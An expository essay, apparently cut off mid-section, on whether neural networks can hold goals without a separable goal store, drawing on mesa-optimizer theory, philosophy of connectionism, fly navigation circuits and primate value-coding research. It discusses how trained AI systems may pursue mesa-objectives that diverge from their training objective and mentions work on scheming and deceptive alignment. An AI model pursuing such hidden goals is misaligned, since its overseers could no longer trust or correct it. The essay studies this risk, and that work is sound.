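# Human goals without a goal store in the brain, and what they show about goals in neural networks

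## The argument from human brains to neural networks

The argument from human brains to neural networks is about what it takes for a machine to have a goal. It comes from research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where people want to know whether a trained system could pursue goals that its makers never gave it. People clearly have goals, yet neuroscientists have not found one place in the brain that stores them separately from knowledge, skills and habits. If people can have goals without such a place, then perhaps a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, can too.

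Ana is trying to stop smoking. She has bought nicotine patches and keeps away from the friends she used to smoke with, but at a party she lights up anyway. People who hear this would say, without needing a brain scan, that Ana has the goal of giving up cigarettes and that the party was a lapse.

Ana's goal connects these actions. Patches and a changed social life have little in common except that both make it easier not to smoke, and if Ana read that chewing gum worked better than patches, she would presumably switch. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a paper on how minds represent goals, goals in general combine with new knowledge in this way. They also combine with each other, so someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can aim to run it uninjured. Goals can override irrational behaviour. This separates them from habits and from desires, which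 may have no effect on what a person does. Ana craves cigarettes and is used to reaching for one, but because of her goal, on most days she doesn't.

Even the cigarette at the party fits, since a person can only lapse from something she was trying to do. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, an essay series on the risks of advanced AI, allows for such cases: a system can be "trying to" achieve a goal without taking the best actions towards it, and people are often in conflict with themselves. He concludes that to work out the goals of an imperfect reasoner, one has to examine the structure of its thinking. Ana's friends can skip that step because they know a great deal about what people tend to want and how they tend to fail, but nobody has such knowledge about a neural network.

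### Training and the objectives it can produce

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes, explains training with a program that tells cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels goes in as 30,000 numbers, and the program should answer 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. At the start its answers are worthless. The programmers choose a cost function, which measures how far the answers lie from the right ones on a stock of labelled pictures. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, which small change would lower the cost, makes all those changes at once, and begins again:

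$$\Delta\theta = -\epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, J for the cost and ε for the step size. After many rounds, the network sorts pictures well. Nobody chose the rule it follows, and that rule may be odd. If dogs were the only white things in the training pictures, a network that answered "dog" to anything white would do as well in training as one that recognized ears and muzzles. In reinforcement learning, the other common method, the network chooses actions and the training process makes the rewarded ones more likely.

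*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of most of the vocabulary for what such a process might produce. The paper first distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs rather than on its effects. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because its designer searched for a shape that would, but which compares no options itself and has no standard to compare them by.

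Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through settings of the parameters for those that do well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the measure it selects by the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected reward. They think training usually produces a network that is a bundle of well-tuned rules of thumb, but it might also produce one that does some searching itself. They suggest that an ordinary network trained to play chess really well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, in which it tries out moves and replies before it picks one. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer (they take *mesa* as Greek for "below", the counterpart of *meta*), and the standard it uses to rank its options is its mesa-objective. The term refers to the whole network, because of the algorithm it runs, and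 not to a smaller agent inside it.

The danger is that nobody specifies the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two objectives like this, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer acts perfectly by its own standard:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

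The symbol π stands for a policy, a rule that turns situations into actions. Each setting θ of the parameters determines a mesa-objective, and the network follows the policy that scores best on it. Training compares settings by how well their policies score on the base objective. It never measures the mesa-objective directly, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior in training get the same score.

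"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates this with a maze. Suppose programmers train an agent to find doors, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in training are red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will earn the same reward. If the trained agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to a blue door, which matches the base objective of reaching doors. It may instead go to the red objects just as competently, or it may fail to navigate competently at all.

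Someone who watched the agent collect red objects would say that it was seeking them. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to pursue its behavioural objective. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method that infers which objective a system's behaviour would best serve. On a loose enough reading, any object has a behavioural objective, but a bottle cap's is only to behave like a bottle cap, which is uninformative. A mesa-optimizer's behavioural objective should be informative, because the system does select its actions by some standard.

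However, the maze alone cannot show that the agent has a mesa-objective. Matthew Barnett made this point with a similar toy world in a 2019 forum post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, in which a small network learns to collect keys. The network looks as though it surveys its options and ranks them by the number of keys they yield, but it may just follow a wall until it sees a key and then move towards it. The behavioural objective is the same in both cases, but only a network that ranks its options has a mesa-objective.

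### The brain as the example

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as a real case in which the base objective and the mesa-objective differ. Evolution is the base optimizer and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes they leave behind, including through relatives. Plants respond with fixed heuristics. Humans, they write, also run "goal-directed optimization algorithms implemented in the brains", and can therefore do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. They can also decide to have no children, which scores poorly on inclusive genetic fitness.

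The comparison does more in the paper than make the terms vivid. It also backs a claim about when mesa-optimizers will arise. Suppose that a system must cope with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and that the training process has a total optimization effort of P to spend. It can spend some of it, f(x), on building a system that does an amount x of searching for itself. It must spread the rest over all N situations. The best choice is then

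$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks and search by the system itself becomes the better option. The paper presents this as a toy model and illustrates it with plants and animals. Plants must have simple policies because evolution has to prepare them for everything in advance, while animals have nervous systems that let them work out what to do on the spot. Humans are the extreme case. The paper also uses humans to explain why a mesa-objective would differ from the base objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Giving the child a dislike of pain requires much less computation.

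The paper's definition is in tension with its main example, humans. Hubinger and colleagues require an objective that the system explicitly represents, and they say that behaviour cannot establish this, but nobody has located such an objective in the human brain. They write of "the objective function stored in the human brain" and observe that it differs from evolution's, but their evidence is that people build computers and that some choose not to have children. This is good evidence about a behavioural objective, but it does not show that the brain stores an objective function.

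"Risks from Learned Optimization" says in a footnote that the situation with evolution is more complicated than the paper presents it, that the analogy is unlikely to survive intense scrutiny, and that it is offered as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". Another footnote qualifies the paper's definition of an optimizer, which requires internal search. The paper is ultimately concerned with systems that push the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective. It assumes that internal search gives a system enough structure to do this and calls the assumption reasonable, but adds that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. If search is not necessary, a system could pursue something coherently and dangerously without being an optimizer by this definition, and people might be systems of that sort.

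Barnett wrote that humans are "clearly not mesa optimizers" by the paper's definition, since most of the optimization people do is implicit. He suspected that a brain making a decision usually weighs at most three or four alternatives, that learned heuristics propose them, and that even the final choice may not involve comparing them against an explicit objective. He cited no experiments for this.

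Some commenters replied that people do sometimes search explicitly, for instance when they plan how to get out of debt. One of them gave the example of three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, Carol would walk out if she found a door open, and Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends the remaining hour planning his escape. The commenter argued that a prison architect should treat Bob like Alice. On this view, a person counts as a mesa-optimizer if explicit search in pursuit of an objective explains even a modest share of their behavior. Another commenter asked why an objective encoded in the connections of a neural network should not count as explicit. Barnett answered that "explicit" ought to mean that the content is easy to extract, and he predicted that nobody would easily extract a coherent reward function from a human brain.

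Ngo had the same worry a year later. He found the definition a promising start, but asked what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. Others have questioned whether there is a single thing to look for. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay on how the brain might produce values, argues that human values are not utility functions, which assign every outcome a number for how good it is, and that people do not maximize one. Its author concedes that much of the account is speculative and the neurophysiology highly contentious. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) approaches the question from psychology. He suspects that searching for one ultimate objective, such as reproductive fitness, is misguided, and he considers the ability to make up new objectives on the fly a mark of human-like intelligence. An objective made up this way need not have been stored beforehand.

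The comparison has spread nonetheless. One of the paper's co-authors used it in *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay on the difference between being optimized and optimizing, to make the point that evolution made people fairly good at replicating but they mostly do not care about replication in itself. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post for general readers, includes the line "I am a mesa-optimizer relative to evolution", and explains that evolution gave its author hunger but left him to work out that there was cheese in the fridge. Hanada (2026) still introduces mesa-optimizers to students by remarking that "a famous example is ourselves", and cites contraception and the taste for sweets. In *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues keep the vocabulary but explain it through the training process rather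 than evolution. In their account, training favours compact algorithms and rewards search in varied environments.

### The steps

The argument here starts from the premise that Ana has a goal. If her brain has no goal store, then having a goal does not require one. One could instead conclude that people are a bad example of a mesa-optimizer.

1. People have goals.
2. The brain has no separate goal store.
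3. So a goal store is not needed for having goals.
4. Whatever makes goal attributions to people true can be present in a network.
5. So a network without a goal store can have goals.

A goal attribution is a statement that a person, animal or machine has a certain goal, such as the one everybody makes about Ana. The move to step 3 works by counterexample, because a single creature that has goals but no store refutes the claim that all goals need a store. The move is sound only if "goal" means the same thing when people say Ana has one as when they ask whether a network does, and that is partly a question about step 4.

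Step 2 depends on two ideas. A goal store is a part of a system that holds its goal and that one could read or change without changing the rest. Separability is the degree to which such a change is possible. Brain research bears on this step in several ways. Neuroscientists have looked for a common-currency value, a single internal scale on which the brain could compare all options. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed action, which depends on what the action is known to bring about and on whether the outcome is wanted now, from habit, which a situation triggers whatever the outcome is worth. To tell them apart, they make the outcome worthless and see whether the action stops, a test called outcome devaluation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes a version in which an experimenter moves the water in a maze, and a rat that soon stops going to the old place counts as acting on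 a goal. Motivation can also change with context, as Ana's seems to have done between the pharmacy and the party.

Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that a system has a goal, and step 4 depends on which of them is right. Representationalism holds that having a goal requires an inner state that stands for the goal and helps to cause action. On that view a network has a goal only if it has such a state, though the state need not be in a separate store. Interpretationism holds that a system has a goal if attributing the goal gives the best systematic account of what the system does. Goal reductionism treats goal talk as only a way of classifying patterns of behaviour, and on that reading step 1 claims less than it appears to. A commenter on Barnett's post, evidently a co-author of the 2019 paper, thought that human goals are not only a matter of interpretation, since neuroscientists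 can study how motivation works in the brain and people experience their own goals directly.

Step 5 concerns only whether a network can have goals. To learn whether any existing network does, researchers have to examine the internals of some networks and test them. They must also account for differences between how networks and brains originate. Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that evolution specifies the brain indirectly, through DNA, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter of a network directly.

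Some writers want to go further than step 5, to a conclusion that concerns the word "mesa-objective" itself:

6. So talk of a network's mesa-objective is justified, even if the network has no goal store.

The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If acting on purpose required a mesa-objective in the strict sense, and people had none, nobody would ever act on purpose. That is absurd, so the strict definition must be too narrow. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one commenter proposed redefining a mesa-optimizer as any system that can usefully be interpreted as having goals, whether or not it searches internally. Under that definition, a system's goal can still differ from the base objective, and the usual worries about such a difference still apply. The co-author was sympathetic. He was willing to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but not the claim that a system's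 own goals will in general differ from the reward that selected it. He admitted that he usually used "mesa-optimiser" in the looser sense himself, "though strictly that's sinful".

Barnett's objection to the strict usage was practical. A researcher who believes that a network has an explicit objective may look for it with interpretability tools, which are methods for reading a network's internal workings, and the search becomes very difficult if the objective is not explicit. Step 6 therefore depends on the difference between clean goal-directedness, where an identifiable part holds the objective, and messy goal-directedness, where the pursuit of a goal arises from many parts at once, as seems to be the case for Ana.

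## A goal store and degrees of separability

The terms clean and messy goal-directedness come from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. He noticed that people who discuss the risks of AI tend to divide a system's mind into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes the system's picture of the world, its ability to plan and its other abilities. When they compare systems with different goals, they usually hold the engine constant and vary the contents of the slot. They also imagine that training could redirect the whole system by rewriting the slot alone.

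That picture fits a clean system. In a messy one, behavior comes from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say where the goals end and the abilities begin. Carlsmith treats this as a spectrum and says he is not fully clear about the distinction. The distinction becomes clearer if we ask what someone with full access to a system's internals could do to it.

### Four tests

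An investigator who could inspect and alter every part of a system, whether a brain, a network or a heating control, could run four tests for a goal store.

- Reading: can she tell which goal the system has from its internal state, without watching what it does?
- Replacement: can she change that state so that the system pursues a different goal, and leave its knowledge and skills as they were?
- Reuse: does one and the same state guide the system in many different situations?
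- Removal: if she destroys the state, does the system stop pursuing the goal and keep its abilities?

Without the reuse test, the other tests would be too easy to pass. If Ana's patches and her new social life came from two unrelated dispositions, a surgeon might be able to alter the one behind the patches without changing anything else, but that disposition would be a rule about buying patches, not Ana's goal.

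Each of these tests can be passed to a greater or lesser degree. An investigator might read the goal correctly nine times out of ten, or only after weeks of recording from the same person. She might be able to tell that Ana's goal involves cigarettes but not that Ana wants to quit. A state might guide behaviour in a few situations or in thousands.

On replacing goals, Carlsmith gives an example in which a goal and a skill overlap. Two people of equal intelligence and fitness apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred cares about neither animals nor money and loves doing this kind of work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will handle the animals less roughly and be distracted by horror. If a surgeon could give Bob Fred's goals by removing his compassion, she would also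 change what he is good at.

On the other hand, people take on new goals easily. Carlsmith points out that if you describe an arbitrary task to someone who has never done it, she will often do a decent job on the first try. He suspects that people are somewhere in the middle of the spectrum. But an instruction works through everything the listener knows about language and the speaker, so it is not quite the same as the replacement test. People's ability to follow instructions shows that one body of knowledge can serve many goals, but it does not show which state in the listener's brain changed or whether anybody could have changed that state directly.

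Removing a part can also mislead, because the part may only pass information along. If someone cuts the wire between a thermostat and a boiler, the heating stops and the thermometer still works, but the wire never held the set temperature. Unlike the wire, a store has to keep its contents when it receives no input.

### Localised and separable

A goal is localised if it sits in one place. People often run this together with separability, but neither implies the other.

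The simplest example needs only two nerve cells. Let *k* be a number for something the animal knows and *g* a number for its goal, and suppose that the two cells fire at the rates

$$a = k + g, \qquad b = k - g$$

Each cell's activity depends on both numbers, so neither cell holds the goal. The goal is half the difference between the two rates, and the knowledge is half their sum. An investigator who wants to raise *g* by 1 can add 1 to *a* and subtract 1 from *b*. The sum stays the same, so what the animal knows doesn't change. With a million cells the arithmetic would be longer, but she could still change the goal alone by replacing one pattern of activity with another. This works only if the rest of the brain uses just the sum and the difference. If some other part responds to cell *a* alone, changing the goal will disturb that part too, and the goal will be only partly separable.

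*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) discusses a word processor that stores the pieces of a sentence at scattered addresses in memory. Someone who inspected the memory would find it hard to say where the sentence is, but someone who knew the system well enough could still erase it without changing any of the others.

If neuroscientists look for a goal module, a brain region that does nothing but hold goals, and find none, they have learned something about localisation. They have not yet shown that the brain has no separate goal store, because a goal could be spread over millions of cells and still be replaceable as a unit.

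### A thermostat and a chess engine

A thermostat passes the tests about as well as anything can. Its owner can read the set point off the dial and replace it without harming the thermometer or the boiler, and the same set point works on frosty mornings and mild evenings. Even so, the set point may not have a part of its own. Some old thermostats contain a metal coil that winds and unwinds with the temperature and tips a switch at one end. The dial rotates the whole coil, so that the switch tips at a different temperature. The coil is the thermometer, and the angle at which it sits is the set point. Nobody can remove the angle and keep the coil, so the removal test has no clear result, even though replacing the set point is easy. Few people would say that a thermostat wants a warm room in the way that Ana wants to stop smoking, so a goal store is evidently not enough for a goal in the full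 sense.

Chess engines have many more abilities that a change of goal could damage. A conventional engine searches several turns ahead and scores each resulting position with a formula called an evaluation function. It plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. The evaluation function looks like the goal store. A programmer can find it in the code, and if she reverses the sign of every score, the same search will look for ways to lose. If she deletes the scores, the engine can still work out the legal moves and look ahead, but it will have no basis for choosing one move over another.

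However, the aim of chess is checkmate, and the engine needs no formula for that when its search reaches one. The evaluation function is for positions where the search has to stop earlier, and it mostly contains knowledge about winning, such as that a rook is worth about five pawns. If the programmer wants the engine to march its king to the far side of the board instead, she has to write a new function, and the old one's knowledge about winning becomes useless. She may also have to revise the search, because programmers speed it up with shortcuts that suit the normal aim, such as assuming that moving is nearly always better than passing. In many newer engines, the evaluation function is itself a trained neural network. A programmer can still replace the whole network, but she cannot read it like a formula.

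So even a system that engineers built with a separate part for scoring positions mixes its goal with some of its knowledge. One might expect an animal's brain, which nobody designed, to mix the two much more.

### The fruit fly's heading

In February 2024, *Nature* published two studies of how fruit flies keep to a direction. Together they come close to amounting to the reading and replacement tests on a living brain.

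Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, tethered flies over a small foam ball floating on air. (Allocentric means relative to the world, and egocentric means relative to the body.) A screen around the fly showed a single vertical blue bar, which shifted as the fly turned, as the sun would. In this setup, flies often walk straight for hundreds of body lengths at an angle to the bar that seems arbitrary and differs from fly to fly.

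The researchers watched two groups of cells through a microscope, using a protein that glows when a cell is active. Earlier work had shown that one group, the EPG neurons, works as a compass: a bump of activity moves through these cells as the fly turns, and its position corresponds to the fly's heading. The other group, the FC2 neurons, also has a bump, which moves from side to side across a structure called the fan-shaped body. While a fly walks straight towards its goal, its heading and its goal are the same, so the researchers could not tell which bump tracked which. They then suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds, which for the fly is equivalent to a turn. The compass bump moved by about 90 degrees. The FC2 bump stayed where it was on average, and the fly then turned until the bar was back in its old position. The researchers analysed only trials in which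 the fly clearly turned back (for FC2, 17 trials from 7 flies), because they could assume that its goal had not changed only in those trials.

Next they tried to give the fly a goal. They bred flies whose FC2 neurons respond to light and used a laser to activate these neurons at one of two places, separated by about half the width of the fan-shaped body. If the position of the bump represents a compass direction, the two places should represent roughly opposite directions. The flies tended to hold one heading while the laser was on the first place and another while it was on the second, and the two headings differed by 166 degrees on average. Flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch headings this way. The treated flies still walked and steered, and they walked faster when they faced the new direction, though flies that were standing still when the laser came on were slower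 or less likely to respond.

The same place also produced different headings in different flies, because each fly's compass has its own learned offset from the bar. An investigator would therefore have to calibrate her readings for each fly before she could tell which way it was trying to go.

The two signals meet in 24 cells called PFL3 neurons. Mussells Pires and colleagues found that the activity of each of these cells fits the formula

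$$f\big(\cos(H-H_{\text{pref}})+d\cos(G-G_{\text{pref}})\big)$$

where *H* is the fly's heading and *G* its goal, both as compass angles. The cell has a heading and a goal direction that it responds to most, H_pref and G_pref. The number *d* is the strength of the goal input relative to the heading input, and *f* is a curve that turns the total input into a firing rate. The cells come in left and right pairs. Both members of a pair receive the same goal input but prefer different headings. When the fly faces its goal, the left cells and the right cells add up to the same total activity. If it has strayed to the right of its goal, the left total is larger and the fly turns left. This arrangement does not need a separate rule for each goal, since a shift in the FC2 bump is enough to change the direction at which the two sides balance.

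Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, independently reached the same conclusion about the PFL3 cells. They compare the circuit to a servomechanism, a device that keeps a machine pointed at a target by measuring how far off it is and turning it back. When such a device points directly away from its target, the command to turn is close to zero, so it can get stuck there. Flies do not get stuck, and Westeinde and colleagues traced this to a related cell type, PFL2, which compares the heading with the same goal and is most active when the fly faces directly away from it. When the researchers activated these cells chemically, flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction, and flies that were walking forward stepped backward.

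The flies also corrected some jumps of the bar vigorously and ignored others. Westeinde and colleagues hypothesize that the brain scales the inputs to these steering cells up or down, which would let it change how firmly the fly keeps to a direction without changing the direction. They inferred each fly's goal from the way it walked and did not record from the cells that carry the goal.

FC2 neurons also seem to be reused across tasks, carrying a goal direction both when the fly tracks a smell and when it walks at an angle to a light. According to *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, a later study of flies that follow the edge of an odour plume, these neurons signal the direction of the plume's boundary before the fly returns to it. They do not determine the fly's behaviour alone, however. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*,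 the goal-directed signal is one of several inputs to a steering neuron that also receives signals about smells and temperature.

The removal test is harder to judge. Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at flies from a constant direction for 30 seconds, which makes flies walk upwind, then stopped the air and jumped the bar by 180 degrees. The flies typically turned back to the direction that had been upwind, so they must have remembered it. When the researchers silenced the compass cells, flies still walked upwind while the air was blowing but did not return to that direction afterwards. When they silenced around ten of the 24 PFL3 cells, flies returned to about one fewer of the six directions than control flies, roughly as the researchers' model predicted. These experiments impaired the flies' ability to use a remembered direction, but they do not show what happens when the direction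 itself is gone, because the researchers did not silence the FC2 neurons.

The FC2 neurons may not store the goal, either. Mussells Pires and colleagues noticed that the bump of activity sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term goal seemed to stay the same, and they conclude that the fly need not keep its goal in this activity. The memory might instead lie in the strengths of the connections to these cells, or in some chemical state within them. The activity would then be a working copy of the goal, which an investigator could still read, and could change to steer the fly.

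Even with that caveat, an evolved brain can hold a compact goal signal, at least for direction of travel. Direction probably suits this kind of signal because a compass angle is a single number, and the fan-shaped body has room to lay out all its possible values side by side. It is hard to imagine a similar layout for goals like Ana's. Flies usually walk in these long straight lines only when they are hungry and hot, but the bump indicates where the fly is going, not why. Neuroscientists have looked for comparable signals in the human prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where the goals are more varied.

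### Whether goals have to be discrete

Philosophers were arguing about mental states without separate stores long before researchers worried about mesa-optimizers. Ramsey and colleagues wrote about connectionist models, the neural networks of their day, as theories of human memory. They concentrated on beliefs but thought the argument extended straightforwardly to desires and similar states. They argued that if networks of a certain kind turn out to be the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once used to explain burning.

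Ramsey and colleagues begin by arguing that people ordinarily take beliefs and desires to be functionally discrete states that have meaning and that cause other mental states and behaviour. They call this cluster of assumptions propositional modularity. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose such states one at a time. Henry, for instance, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Discrete states can also cause behaviour one at a time. Suppose a woman goes to her office, where she wants to send some e-mails and talk to her research assistant. People assume that there is a fact about which desire made her go. It may have been only the wish to see her assistant, even if the e-mails would have been reason enough on another day.

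Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that seems to have nothing of the kind. Network A had 16 input units, four middle units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not in the training set. No part of the network represents any one of these sentences. Nearly every connection contributes to every answer, so they argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of a particular sentence played a role in a given answer. They trained a second network, Network B, on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the new belief.

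Network A has only about seventy adjustable numbers, so it also shows that information can be confined to a small place and still be hard to separate. The comparison with Network B is weaker evidence, because two separately trained networks can differ everywhere for many reasons. Their differences do not rule out adding one sentence to Network A through a well-chosen change to its connections, as the replacement test requires.

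The argument applies to brains as well as machines. If Ana's brain stores things as Network A does, there is no fact about whether she bought the patches because she wants to stop smoking or because she wants to please her doctor. By the reasoning of Ramsey and colleagues, she would then have no goals. Anyone who uses the argument to deny that networks have goals must also deny that people have them, or show that brains store things differently. Ramsey and colleagues took no side on whether the networks were good models of people. They remarked that readers who find it absurd to deny that people have beliefs and desires could treat the argument as a case against such models.

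Some critics replied that the discrete states might exist in a hidden form, which the word processor example is meant to illustrate. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule this out and that finding such states would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on their critics. In 1990 nobody had good tools to settle the matter, but researchers can now try to edit goals inside trained networks. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, gave what they called a concrete counterexample, a simple network in which one can add or delete a single stored item even though the item is spread over the network. One can object that whatever acts discretely in such a network is, to that extent, not really distributed. But if "distributed" simply means "inseparable", then distributed networks have no separable beliefs by definition,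 and whether any particular network is distributed becomes an open question.

Other critics proposed that a belief is the pattern of activity in the middle units when the network receives the sentence. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but the activity is there only while the network is processing the sentence. Goals last too. Ana wants to give up smoking even when she is asleep, and in the fly the FC2 bump could drift while the goal seemed to stay the same. Ramsey and colleagues also argued that if beliefs are instead lasting dispositions to produce such patterns, the dispositions in Network A are inseparable, and one cannot be active while another is inactive. The philosopher Clark argued that a single belief can be a cause even when the system does not store it separately. Stich, one of Ramsey's two coauthors,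 called the proposal clever but disagreed.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, makes the reply that matters most for goals. She accepts that everyday psychology is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour in which beliefs and desires are discrete, but denies that it includes claims about how the brain or a network realizes them. Her example is sickle cell anaemia. The gene that causes the disease is a discrete item with its own effect in genetics, even though the complicated structure that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Nobody concludes from this that the gene does not cause the disease. In the same way, Ana's goal could be a distinct cause of what she does even if nothing distinct in a description of her nerve cells corresponded to it.

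Egan also points out that beliefs are not perfectly discrete. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can reach him by phone. Similarly, if Ana stops wanting to give up smoking, she will probably lose interest in whether gum works better than patches, though she will still know where the pharmacy is. Everyday talk about goals seems to need only this moderate separability, which a person could have without a physically distinct goal store in the brain.

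We could also give up the idea that beliefs and goals are inner states, as interpretationists do. Ana could then fail every test in this section and still have her goal. Van Gelder, in *Not The Mind's New Science?*, treats research on networks as evidence about whether interpretationists are right. Egan's reply is less radical, because she still requires the goal to be among the causes of what Ana does. An investigator could look for that cause inside a brain or a network, even if it is not a slot.

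## Value signals and current goals in the human brain

Step 2 of the argument is that the brain has no separate goal store. Neuroscientists have rarely asked directly whether such a store exists. Some have looked for signals that track how good an option is, and others for signals that show which task a person is about to do.

In the first of these searches, value means how good an option is for whoever is choosing. A goal is a state that someone tries to bring about. At the party, a cigarette has a high value for Ana until she smokes one, and then its value drops, but her goal of giving up smoking stays the same all evening.

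In the chess engine, the scores are values. Someone who recorded only the scores would learn which positions the engine scores highest, but not the formula that produces the scores. Altering one score might change one move without giving the engine a new goal. Similarly, cells that track the value of each option would carry the result of a valuation, while the standard used to reach it could be elsewhere in the brain or spread over everything the animal has learned about food.

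A common-currency value signal would therefore not be a goal store. It would still matter for step 2, because it would be the brain's closest equivalent to the output of the "objective function" that Hubinger and colleagues wrote about. If every choice depended on one such number, an investigator could trace back from it to what produces it.

### Juice choices in monkeys

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices. On each trial a screen showed how much of each juice was on offer, and the monkey chose by moving its eyes.

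Because the amounts varied, the choices revealed an exchange rate between the juices. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple juice, prefers four drops of apple to one of grape, and chooses each about equally often when offered three drops of apple or one of grape. One drop of grape is then worth three drops of apple to this monkey, and the researchers can put every offer on a single scale.

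Of the 931 cells they recorded, 505 (54%) changed their activity with the offer. These cells were of three main kinds. Offer value cells tracked the value of one particular juice, chosen value cells tracked the value of whatever the monkey picked, and taste cells indicated only which juice it picked. If the monkey in the example chose between one drop of grape and six of apple, it would take the apple. The offer value cells for grape would signal 3, those for apple 6, and the chosen value cells 6. Fewer than 5% of the cells depended on which side of the screen a juice appeared on or where the monkey moved its eyes, so the value signals were tied to the juices rather than the movements.

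Other laboratories extended the result. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, review experiments in which monkeys traded the amount of juice against delay or physical effort. In one, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the activity of orbitofrontal cells varied with the value that this trade implied. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the primary function of the orbitofrontal cortex is to compute the value of goods.

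In people, researchers mostly have to use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for the activity of large groups of cells. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) pooled 206 such studies. In some regions, activity rose with value in some studies and fell with it in others, which may mean these regions respond to anything important, good or bad. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the frontal lobe) and the ventral striatum (a structure deep in the brain), activity mostly rose with value, for both money and things like food.

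A later meta-analysis, *Economic value in the Brain*, covers only studies that measured value by asking participants the most they would pay for an item, under auction rules that make an honest answer the best one. Across 24 studies with 731 participants, willingness to pay correlated with activity in the ventral striatum on both sides of the brain and in parts of the frontal lobe.

These results agree fairly well, but not completely. Imaging studies often find value signals nearer the midline than recordings from monkeys do, which Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call puzzling because the two areas have different connections and few connections with each other.

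### Reward signals across the whole brain

The imaging studies above mostly compare a region's average activity under different conditions. Vickery, Chun and Lee (2011), in *Ubiquity and Specificity of Reinforcement Signals throughout the Human Brain*, analysed the fine pattern of activity within each region instead. People played simple games against a computer while in a scanner, and the researchers trained a program to identify from a region's pattern whether the player had just won or lost. The pattern can differ between wins and losses even when the average activity is the same. The program succeeded in almost every region they tested, in the cortex and below it.

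The International Brain Laboratory has since made a similar survey with single cells. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings by 12 laboratories from 139 mice doing the same task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a small wheel to bring it to the centre. If it turned the wheel the right way it got water, and otherwise it heard a burst of noise and had to wait two seconds. The probes passed through 279 brain areas, and the main analyses cover 62,857 cells in 201 of them.

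Some kinds of information were more widespread in the brain than others. Only 0.5% of the cells responded to the side the picture appeared on once the researchers had allowed for other factors, and about 4% reflected the mouse's coming choice. But in nearly all regions, the researchers could tell from activity just after the outcome whether the mouse had been right.

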